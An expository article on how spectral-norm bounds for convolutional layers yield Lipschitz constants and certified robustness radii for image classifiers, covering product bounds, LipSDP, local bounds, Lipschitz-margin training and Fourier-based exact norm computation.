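# Spectral-norm bounds for convolutional layers and the robustness certificates built on them

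## What is the spectral norm of a convolutional layer, and what has it to do with robustness?

A convolutional layer is the standard building block of neural networks that process images. It slides a small array of learned weights, called the kernel or filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The spectral norm of the layer is the largest factor by which it can increase the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of a change in its input. With an upper bound on the spectral norm of every layer in a network, we can calculate a certified radius, a distance around a given image within which no change to the image alters the network's answer.

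Such guarantees matter because a hardly visible change to a picture can make an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", choose the wrong class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x, picked a wrong class, and used numerical optimisation to look for the shortest change r that would make a network assign x + r to that class. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see, called an adversarial perturbation. Random noise is much less harmful. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change can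 therefore matter far more than its size, and random tests rarely find the harmful directions.

The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report on a network that classifies 94.78% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. This limit applies to each pixel value separately, whereas the spectral norm concerns the Euclidean length of the whole change. They also point out that testing with known attacks gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where those fail. A guarantee has to cover every possible change, including those nobody has thought to try. One way to get such a guarantee is to bound how much each layer can amplify a change.

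### A convolutional layer as a matrix

A colour image enters a network as three channels, one each for red, green and blue, and every channel is an n × n grid of numbers. Later layers work with more channels, often hundreds. A layer that turns c_in channels into c_out channels has a kernel K of size c_out × c_in × h × w, where h and w are the height and width of the patch that it covers. The output in channel c at row r and column s is

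$$Y_{c,r,s}=\sum_{d}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}K_{c,d,k,l}\;X_{d,\,r+k,\,s+l},$$

where d runs over the input channels and k and l run over the patch. The weight K_{c,d,k,l} does not depend on r or s: the layer applies the same weights at every position.

Without padding, a convolution produces one output for each position where the filter fits entirely inside the image (*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, 2016). A filter of width 3 on a row of 4 pixels therefore gives 2 outputs, and the image shrinks. Zero padding avoids this by surrounding the image with zeros. Circular padding wraps the image around instead, so a filter that extends past the right edge uses pixels from the left edge. Practical networks commonly use zero padding, while much of the theory assumes circular padding because the algebra is simpler. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between successive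 outputs, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the height and width of the output.

None of these choices changes the central fact, which is that the layer only multiplies inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. (It may also add a constant, the bias, to each output channel.) It is therefore a linear map, and a matrix can represent it. Flatten the input into one long column of numbers, do the same with the output, and there is a matrix J with

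$$\mathrm{vec}(Y)=J\,\mathrm{vec}(X).$$

J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output entry changes with each input entry. These rates generally depend on the input, but for a linear map they are constant.

A small example will serve throughout. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, use the one-dimensional filter [1, 2, −1] on a row of five numbers with circular padding. Each output is one input, plus twice the next, minus the one after that. The matrix J has one row for each output and one column for each input:

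| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Output 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix has 25 entries but only three weights. Each weight appears once in each of the five rows, and each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. The other ten entries stay zero throughout training because each output depends only on the inputs in its patch.

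Zero padding changes the matrix very little. With circular padding, centring the filter on each position puts the weight 2 on the diagonal and only reorders the rows. Zero padding then replaces the two entries that wrapped around the corners with zeros. In *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) write out both patterns for a row of four numbers and extend them to images, where the same banded structure appears in blocks inside larger blocks.

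### The largest stretch

If the input of the small example changes by a vector v, the output changes by Jv. The stretch factor, which is the length of Jv divided by the length of v, depends on the direction of v. If only the first number rises by 1, the output changes by the first column of J, (1, 0, 0, −1, 2), so the stretch factor is the length of that column, √6 ≈ 2.449. If all five numbers rise by the same amount, every output rises by twice that amount, since 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the stretch factor is 2.

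Singular values describe these stretches completely. A matrix sends the set of all vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the half-lengths of its axes. Each singular value σ comes with a pair of unit vectors such that Jv = σu: the input direction v comes out along u, σ times as long. The spectral norm is the largest singular value,

$$\|J\|_2=\max_{\|v\|_2=1}\|Jv\|_2 .$$

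Singla and Feizi calculate a spectral norm of 2.760 for the running filter. The filter stretches inputs most in roughly the direction v = (−0.632, −0.195, 0.512, 0.512, −0.195).

Robustness calls for a statement about functions rather than matrices, and the Lipschitz constant supplies it. For a function f it is the smallest L such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

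If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a single linear layer f(x) = Jx + b, the smallest such L is exactly the spectral norm ‖J‖₂. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gives the proof for a whole family of norms. The bias cancels in the difference, so f(x) − f(x′) = J(x − x′). Since x − x′ can be any non-zero vector, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance is the largest value of ‖Ja‖₂/‖a‖₂ over all a ≠ 0, which is ‖J‖₂.

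*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this result for dense and convolutional layers together and writes the Lipschitz constant as ‖θ‖₂, where θ may be a weight matrix or a convolution kernel. The paper adds that the norm is that of the associated linear operator, which for a convolutional layer is J, with its repeated rows. Laying the kernel out as a smaller matrix generally gives a different norm.

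There is some evidence that the most stretched direction is also a dangerous one for real networks. In an experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) shifted each image in the direction in which the network's output changed fastest at that image. This fooled the network more readily than shifting the image in most other directions. For large steps, however, the measured stretch was much smaller than the Lipschitz constant at the starting image.

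### Why direct calculation fails

Any numerical package can quickly compute the singular values of a 5 × 5 matrix, but the Jacobian of a real layer is much larger. For a kernel of size 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for the ImageNet collection of photographs, Singla and Feizi give the size of the Jacobian as 802,816 × 150,528.

The matrix has 3 × 224² = 150,528 columns, one for each input value. Singla and Feizi's example has 802,816 = 64 × 112² rows, which corresponds to a layer with stride 2, such as the first layer of the ResNet-18 network. Their theorem assumes stride 1 and an output as large as the input, which would give 64 × 224² = 3,211,264 rows. The example therefore understates the size of the matrix in their setting by a factor of four.

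Even the smaller matrix has about 121 billion entries, or 483 gigabytes at four bytes each, and all of them come from a kernel with 9,408 weights. Each row has at most 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 non-zero entries, one in 1,024, and a program can store only those. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) gives an algorithm that builds such a sparse matrix for any zero padding and stride. But the standard method, a full singular value decomposition, still produces large dense matrices of singular vectors, and Grishina and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows with the cube of the matrix size. A network also has many layers, and their weights change at every training step. Practical methods therefore have to exploit the repetition in J or compute something other than the exact norm.

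### Exact values, estimates and upper bounds

An exact method computes ‖J‖₂. An estimate should be close to ‖J‖₂ but may be above or below it. An upper bound is proven to be at least ‖J‖₂, although it may be much larger. The tightness ratio, the bound divided by the true norm, measures how loose the bound is, and a ratio of 1 means that the bound is exact.

The spectral norm of the example filter is at most 4. The filter's output change is a sum of three shifted copies of the input change, with weights 1, 2 and −1. Under circular padding, a shift does not alter a vector's length, so the output change can be at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 times as long as the input change. The exact norm is 2.760, so the tightness ratio is 4/2.760 ≈ 1.45.

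Singla and Feizi describe several earlier methods that estimate the norm by laying the kernel out as a matrix with c_out rows and h·w·c_in columns and taking that matrix's spectral norm. For the running example, the matrix is the single row [1, 2, −1], with norm √6 ≈ 2.449, about 11% below the true value. The gap can be much wider in a trained network. For the first layer of ResNet-18, Singla and Feizi's figures give an estimate of 28.89/7 ≈ 4.13, while the exact norm for circular padding is 15.92.

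Underestimating the norm can make a robustness guarantee false, while overestimating it only makes the guarantee weaker than it could be. Suppose a prediction is safe as long as the output of the example filter moves by less than 2.6. Dividing 2.6 by the estimate of 2.449 suggests that every input change shorter than 1.06 is harmless. But a change of length 1 in the worst direction moves the output by 2.76, which exceeds the limit, so the guarantee is unjustified. The upper bound of 4 gives a safe distance of 2.6/4 = 0.65, which is less than the 0.94 that the exact norm would justify, but the guarantee holds.

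Testing input changes can underestimate the norm, because the change that is stretched most may not be among those tried. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), an empirically computed constant was about three orders of magnitude below the largest local Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, the standard algorithm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. But each estimate is still the stretch of a particular vector, so the estimates approach the norm from below. According to Luo and colleagues, the error shrinks at each step by a factor that depends on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, so convergence is slow when the two are close.

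Published work does not always separate exact norms, which guarantee a bound, from estimates, which do not. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) rescales a kernel so that the layer's norm is at most 1, dividing by the exact norm when it is practical to compute and otherwise by an estimate from five steps of power iteration. Only the exact norm guarantees the bound, because the estimate can be slightly too small, and dividing by it then leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1.

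In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples and also computed upper bounds for the layers of AlexNet. The bound was 2.75 for the first convolutional layer and between 7 and 11 for the other four. They pointed out that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, but small enough bounds would rule them out, and they proposed penalising the bounds during training.

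## How do bounds on single layers become a guarantee for a whole network?

A network applies its layers one after another, so each layer can stretch a change that earlier layers have already stretched. Suppose a layer f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the next layer, g, has constant L_g. Then for any two inputs,

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(x'))\|_2\;\le\;L_g\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\;\le\;L_g L_f\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The left inequality is the definition of L_g applied to the vectors f(x) and f(x′), and the right one is the definition of L_f. The pair therefore has a constant of at most L_g·L_f. Adding further layers one at a time gives the product bound for K layers:

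$$L\;\le\;L_1L_2\cdots L_K .$$

The product of upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but a single estimate that is too low can make the product smaller than the true constant.

Szegedy and colleagues gave this product in 2013, alongside their bounds for AlexNet. Scaman and Virmaux wrote in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that they knew of no earlier upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

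### The components between the convolutions

Each convolutional layer contributes its spectral norm to the product, and so does each fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The product also needs a constant for each of the other components.

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This never moves two numbers further apart, so ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and doesn't change the product of the layers' constants. For any activation that acts on each number separately, the constant is its steepest slope. Luo and colleagues give 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Scaman and Virmaux had listed 1 for the sigmoid, which is too high but leaves the bound valid. Using 1 for GELU would omit a factor of 1.13¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 over ten layers and could make the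 bound too low.

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of it, and max-pooling keeps the largest number in each window. Szegedy and colleagues gave max-pooling the constant 1, as did Scaman and Virmaux, but this holds only if the windows do not overlap. With 3 × 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, a single bright pixel can be the largest number in four windows. Raising it by 1 then raises four outputs by 1, so the output change has length √4 = 2. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the constant is at most √m if no input lies in more than m windows. An average of four numbers has constant 1/2, so average pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows halves the bound.

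A residual block computes x + φ(x), using a shortcut to add the input x to the output of a branch φ. The block's output changes by at most the combined sizes of the changes in x and φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L_φ, where L_φ is the branch's constant. This bound can grow quickly with depth. Ten blocks whose branches all have constant 1 multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bound can also be much too large for a single block. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and has constant 0.5, while the rule gives 1.5. Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network without loops whose branches are added where they meet, by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and summing the products.

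Batch normalisation rescales each channel using the mean and variance of its values. During training these come from the current batch of images. At inference, when the finished network classifies new images, they are fixed numbers μ_c and σ_c², and the layer maps a value x in channel c to

$$\gamma_c\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c ,$$

where γ_c and β_c are learned and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only the factor in front of x matters for stretching, so the layer's constant is the largest value of |γ_c|/√(σ_c² + ε) over all channels. It can be large. With γ_c = 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1, the layer multiplies changes in that channel by almost 10.

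A convolution followed by batch normalisation's per-channel rescaling is still linear, so Tsuzuku and colleagues compute one norm for the pair. We can do this by multiplying the kernel weights of each output channel by that channel's factor and treating the result as a single convolution. The joint norm is never larger than the product of the two separate norms. Earlier training methods penalised the norms of kernels but ignored batch normalisation. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the normalisation layers could undo the penalty's effect by scaling the channels back up.

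Some components have no finite Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues give the example of standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation of transformer networks, which can amplify changes in its input without limit as the input grows. The product bound gives no finite guarantee for a network containing such a component unless we restrict the component's inputs to a bounded region.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

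A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. (Many networks convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, but this keeps their order, so the proof can use the scores directly.) The margin M is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class.

Let t be the predicted class and i any other class. Suppose a change δ to the image moves their scores by a_t and a_i. Their gap then shrinks by a_i − a_t. Because (a_i − a_t)² ≤ 2(a_t² + a_i²), and because a_t and a_i are only two entries of the whole change in the scores,

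$$|a_i-a_t|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a_t^2+a_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The gap was at least M to begin with. Class i therefore cannot overtake class t as long as √2·L·‖δ‖₂ is less than M, and this holds for every i. The certified radius is

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The √2 covers the worst case, in which the score of the predicted class falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount.

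If a network has three layers with norms 2, 1.5 and 1, with ReLU between them, the product bound is 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. An image with margin 0.9 then has a certified radius of 0.9/(√2 × 3) ≈ 0.212. If our bound on each layer is 1.5 times too high, the product is too high by a factor of 1.5³ = 3.375, and the radius falls to 0.063. Researchers who work with small colour photographs often test at radius 36/255 ≈ 0.141, where this image can be certified with the exact norms but not with the looser bounds.

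The certified radius depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant, so a small constant alone doesn't guarantee a large radius. If we divide all the scores by 10, the constant and the margin both become ten times smaller, and the radius doesn't change.

We can do better by treating the last layer separately. In most classifiers this layer is fully connected: it computes the score of class i as w_i·h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is the output of all the earlier layers and w_i is row i of the weight matrix W. The gap between classes t and i depends only on the difference between their rows, so a change δ can shrink it by at most ‖w_t − w_i‖₂·L_h·‖δ‖₂, where L_h bounds the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. This gives

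$$r=\min_{i\ne t}\;\frac{f_t(x)-f_i(x)}{L_h\,\|w_t-w_i\|_2}.$$

With the same layer bounds, this radius is never smaller than M/(√2 L), because ‖w_t − w_i‖₂ is at most √2·‖W‖₂. It can be much larger when the rows are similar. Suppose the network in the example has two classes, with last-layer rows (0.745, 0) and (0.596, 0.447). The matrix still has norm 1, but the difference between its rows has length only 0.4714. The radius becomes 0.9/(3 × 0.4714) ≈ 0.636, three times the earlier figure. Tsuzuku and colleagues state both forms and use the row-difference form in their experiments.

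Certifying an image adds almost no computation. We compute the constant once for the finished network, and each certificate then takes only a few divisions using the scores the network already produces.

### What a Euclidean guarantee covers

The prediction stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not it is correct. We can therefore compute a radius for an image whose true class is unknown, but a wrong prediction can also have a large radius.

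The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which translates poorly into a limit on each pixel value. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3 × 32² = 3,072 values, so changing every value by d produces a change of length d·√3072 ≈ 55.4d. This stays within 36/255 only if d is at most about 0.65/255. Images normally store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the guarantee does not cover a shift of every value by one step. It allows larger changes per value when fewer values change. It covers any change of 35 steps to one value, or of one step to each of 1,000 values, since √1000 ≈ 31.6 is less than 36.

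The attack that Salvatore and colleagues used could shift every value by up to 8/255. On a 32 × 32 image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate would need a radius more than twelve times 36/255 to rule it out.

Tsuzuku and colleagues had the same difficulty with 28 × 28 greyscale images. Their median certified radius of 1.02 guaranteed robustness to changes of only 1.02/28 ≈ 0.036 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kolter and Wong had trained the same network with a method designed for per-pixel limits, and could guarantee 0.1 for more than 94% of examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues concede that their result is weaker by this measure, but their method takes much less computation and applies to more kinds of network.

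Many networks begin by dividing the pixel values by a standard deviation. This division counts as a layer, so its Lipschitz constant belongs in the product. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the constant is 4, and leaving it out makes the reported radii four times too large.

### How far the product can overshoot

The main objection to the product bound is that it may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius needlessly small. Two tiny layers are enough to show the problem:

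$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad BA=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Layer A preserves changes in the first coordinate and shrinks changes in the second to a tenth. Layer B does the same with the coordinates swapped. Both have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, but the two layers together shrink every change to a tenth of its length. The certified radius is therefore ten times smaller than it could be, and tighter bounds on single layers can't fix this because both layer norms are already exact.

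The product of the layers' spectral norms is exact only if the direction in which each layer's output changes most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs between layers have a limited ability to align these directions, because they can only switch coordinates off. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which each layer stretches one direction far more than all the others, and these directions are random and independent. In wide layers, even with the best choice of coordinates to switch off, only a fraction 1/π of the stretch passes through each ReLU. With K layers, the product is therefore too high by a factor of about π^(K−1), or 97 for five layers. Trained layers are neither random nor dominated by a single direction, and Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the best improvement one could hope for.

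Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for two layers with a ReLU in between. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses the on-off pattern of the ReLUs, a list σ of zeros and ones that records which of the n hidden units are on. The network's Jacobian is M₂·diag(σ)·M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the weight matrices, and the Lipschitz constant is its largest norm over all patterns that can occur. Scaman and Virmaux choose M₁ and M₂ so that every pattern occurs and the squared norm equals σᵀHσ for a positive definite matrix H. Maximizing such an expression over all 2ⁿ patterns is a known NP-hard problem. Because the result concerns only exact computation in the worst case, it does not rule out upper bounds tighter than the product of the layer bounds.

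Scaman and Virmaux propose one such bound, SeqLip. It splits the network into pairs of neighbouring layers and finds the worst ReLU pattern for each pair, so it takes account of how well neighbours line up. In 2018 they tested it on fully connected networks with 20 units per layer and two inputs, few enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. The last column of the table gives the product divided by the grid-search result.

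| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant less than triples between four layers and ten, while the product grows almost 600-fold. SeqLip removes part of the excess but is still about 144 times too high at ten layers. It is also hard to compute, because checking every pattern is feasible only for about 20 units (a million patterns). For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. This search may miss the worst pattern, so the result is no longer a proven upper bound.

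The norms that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet's five convolutional and three fully connected layers multiply to about 793,000. Even a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009, far below one brightness step. Scaman and Virmaux used different weights and obtained a product of 36 million and an approximate SeqLip value of 5.5 million. They could not tell how close either figure was to the true Lipschitz constant, because the input has too many dimensions for a grid search.

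### Bounding all the layers together

A more accurate approach bounds the whole network by solving one optimisation problem. The best-known version is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) restates its central theorem, and the two-layer case shows how it works.

Let the input change by a, and let b be the resulting change in the outputs of the ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so each b_i lies between 0 and (W₁a)_i, the change in what enters that unit. It follows that b_i((W₁a)_i − b_i) ≥ 0 for every unit. Now choose a non-negative weight λ_i for each unit, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of these weights, and look for a number F > 0 such that

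$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12W_1^{\top}\Lambda\\[2pt] -\tfrac12\Lambda W_1 & \Lambda-F\,W_2^{\top}W_2\end{pmatrix}$$

is positive definite, which means that multiplying it by any non-zero vector from both sides gives a positive number. If we do this with the vector (a, b) and rearrange, we get

$$\|a\|_2^2-F\,\|W_2b\|_2^2\;>\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i\big((W_1a)_i-b_i\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

W₂b is the change in the network's output, so its length is less than √(1/F) times the length of a. Every F that passes the test therefore gives a valid upper bound √(1/F), and the solver looks for the largest such F. This is a semidefinite program, a problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns has to stay positive definite or semidefinite.

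LipSDP gives the true constant for the pair A and B above. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 200, F can come as close as we like to 100, which gives √(1/100) = 0.1. A variant that takes less computation, LipSDP-Layer, uses the same λ for every unit in a layer. The best choice is λ ≈ 3.96, which gives F ≈ 3.92 and a bound of 0.505, about half the product bound and five times the true constant.

However, the matrix contains a block for every layer, and Xu and Sivaranjani describe the computation needed to solve the problem as growing exponentially with depth. Their earlier paper, *ECLipsE* (2024), replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, each about the size of one layer's weight matrix, so the computation grows linearly with depth. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small program with a formula and gives a somewhat looser bound.

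These methods are still hard to apply to convolutions because they work with a layer's full weight matrix, which for a convolution is the Jacobian J. A layer with 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 outputs, so a method that gives every unit its own λ needs 65,536 of them. Several groups have adapted semidefinite methods to convolutional networks, among them Pauli and colleagues, whose work Xu and Sivaranjani cite. But in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) judged that the existing whole-network estimators required too much computation to use during training. They use the product of the layers' norms, which they call a loose bound, because it needs only one norm per layer.

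### Bounds that hold near one image

A Lipschitz constant for the whole network must hold for every possible input, including arrays of numbers that look nothing like a photograph, but a certificate for one image needs only a bound that holds near that image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the product of the layer bounds grows exponentially with depth, while the network may be much flatter around a given input, and proves that a local bound is enough to rule out adversarial examples there.

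Let L_R be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant within distance R of the image x. The argument of the radius proof still works as long as the changed image stays inside that region, so the certified radius is

$$r=\min\!\left(R,\;\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L_R}\right).$$

The choice of R involves a trade-off. A small region usually has a small L_R, but the radius can never exceed R.

The 2025 method of Xu and Sivaranjani exploits this. It works through the network layer by layer and bounds the values that can reach each activation when the input stays within the region. If only positive numbers can reach a ReLU, its slope is 1, and the semidefinite program can use this value instead of the whole range from 0 to 1. Narrower ranges give a tighter bound. Xu and Sivaranjani report that for very small regions the bound comes close to the norm of the network's Jacobian at the centre, and no valid local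 bound can be lower than this norm. Computation time again grows linearly with depth, and they report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. Their networks are ordinary feedforward networks with an explicit weight matrix for each layer. The calculation has to be repeated for every image, whereas the product bound is calculated once for all images.

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack arises in a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The product bound was about 39.9 times their estimate of the global Lipschitz constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one. The shortest harmful change found by an attack called DeepFool was 1.82 times the radius based on the local constant. Almost all of the slack therefore came from multiplying layer bounds, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. These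 ratios are rough because the constants were estimated from the steepest slope among 100 random points near each image. This method can only underestimate them, so 39.9 may be too high. The search for the global constant also covered only points near test images, and the network may be much steeper elsewhere.

### Training the network to fit the bound

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the network to get larger certified radii from the same bound. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, sets a target radius c and adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the training loss, where L is the current product bound. The network then classifies a training image correctly only if the correct class's original score exceeds every other by more than √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius above c. Training therefore pushes toward larger margins and a smaller L.

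With this training, the product bound fell from 39.9 to 1.42 times the estimated global constant, and the other two ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than 0.97, the median length of the harmful changes that the DeepFool attack found for the ordinary network.

One step of power iteration per update is enough to track the norms, and it adds only about as much computation as one more image in each batch. These estimates are good enough for training, but the final certificate needs true upper bounds.

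On a 16-layer residual network that read house numbers from street photographs, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.31% to 96.38%. Under an attack with changes of length 0.5, accuracy rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. The guarantees covered much smaller changes, with a median certified radius of just over 0.029. A modified version of the network with a larger target radius reached a median above 0.08, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 86%. If c is too large, the best the network can do is give the same answer for every image, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

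Part of this loss comes from the product bound itself. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2. The second adds the two results and also has norm √2, so the product is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that, when distances are measured by the largest coordinate, no ReLU network can compute |x| with a layer-by-layer bound below 2, and that the bound gets looser for functions that change slope more often. If training forces the product below 2, the network can no longer represent |x|, even though that function's Lipschitz constant is only 1.

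## How can the norm be computed exactly, and what does that cost?

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every convolutional layer, but fully decomposing the Jacobian J takes too much computation even for layers with few channels, as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) points out. With circular padding and stride 1, a Fourier transform avoids this by splitting J into many small matrices whose norms are easy to compute. Alternatively, power iteration can find the largest singular value by applying the convolution repeatedly, without constructing J.

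### What a convolution does to a wave

In the case of one channel and one dimension, a filter with weights K₀, K₁, …, K_{w−1} acts on a row of n numbers with circular padding. Let the input be the wave x_s = e^{iωs}, where e^{iθ} = cos θ + i sin θ and i² = −1. Its real part is a cosine wave, and the frequency ω is the angle by which the wave advances from one position to the next. Because the row wraps around, the wave must repeat every n positions, which allows only the n frequencies ω = 2πj/n, with j = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

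The output at position r is

$$y_r=\sum_k K_k\,e^{i\omega(r+k)}=\Big(\sum_k K_k\,e^{i\omega k}\Big)\,e^{i\omega r}.$$

The sum in brackets does not depend on r, so the output is the same wave multiplied by one complex number, which we call G(ω). Its absolute value is the factor by which the layer scales the wave's height, and its angle determines how far the layer shifts the wave along the row.

The n waves are perpendicular to one another, so every input is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way, and the squared length of an input or output is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. Since the layer multiplies each part by its own G(ω), it cannot stretch any input more than it stretches the most amplified wave. The spectral norm is therefore the largest |G(ω)| among the n allowed frequencies.

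For the running filter [1, 2, −1],

$$G(\omega)=1+2e^{i\omega}-e^{2i\omega}=e^{i\omega}\,(2-2i\sin\omega),\qquad |G(\omega)|^2=4+4\sin^2\omega .$$

For a row of five numbers, the allowed frequencies are 0°, ±72° and ±144°. The corresponding singular values are 2 (once), 2.760 (twice) and 2.320 (twice). The largest, 2.760, matches the norm that Singla and Feizi give. The squares of the five singular values add up to 30, which equals the sum of the squared entries of J, as it should.

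The most stretched direction, quoted earlier, is also a wave. Its five entries are −0.632 times the cosines of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, which make one full cosine cycle around the row.

### One small matrix per frequency

An image has two dimensions and usually several channels. The waves become e^{i(ω₁r+ω₂s)}, with one frequency down the image and one across it, and there are n² of them. Suppose that every input channel carries the same wave, with height a_d in channel d. Each output channel then carries that wave too, and its heights are the entries of G(ω)a, where

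$$G(\omega)=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}K_{:,:,k,l}\;e^{i(\omega_1k+\omega_2l)} .$$

Here K_{:,:,k,l} is the c_out × c_in matrix of weights at position (k, l) of the patch. The layer mixes channels but never mixes frequencies. If we describe inputs and outputs by their wave heights instead of their pixel values, J becomes block-diagonal: it has n² blocks of size c_out × c_in, one for each frequency, and zeros everywhere else. This change of description is unitary, which means that it preserves lengths, so it leaves the singular values alone. The singular values of J are those of all the blocks together, and

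$$\|J\|_2=\max_{\omega}\|G(\omega)\|_2 ,$$

where ω runs over the n² allowed pairs.

We have to combine the channels at each frequency before taking the norm. Suppose a layer has two input channels and one output channel, with filter [1, 1] on the first input and [1, −1] on the second. On a row of even length, each filter alone has norm 2, but the first reaches it for a constant input and the second for an input that alternates in sign. The layer's matrix at frequency ω is (1 + e^{iω}, 1 − e^{iω}), which has norm 2 for every ω. Combining the two filters' separate norms would overestimate the layer's norm as √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83.

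Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved this result for layers with many channels and turned it into a short procedure:

1. Pad each h × w filter with zeros until it is as large as the image, n × n.
2. Apply a two-dimensional fast Fourier transform, an efficient algorithm for the sums above, to each of the c_out·c_in padded filters.
3. For each of the n² frequencies, collect the transformed values into a c_out × c_in matrix.
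4. Compute the singular values of these matrices and keep the largest.

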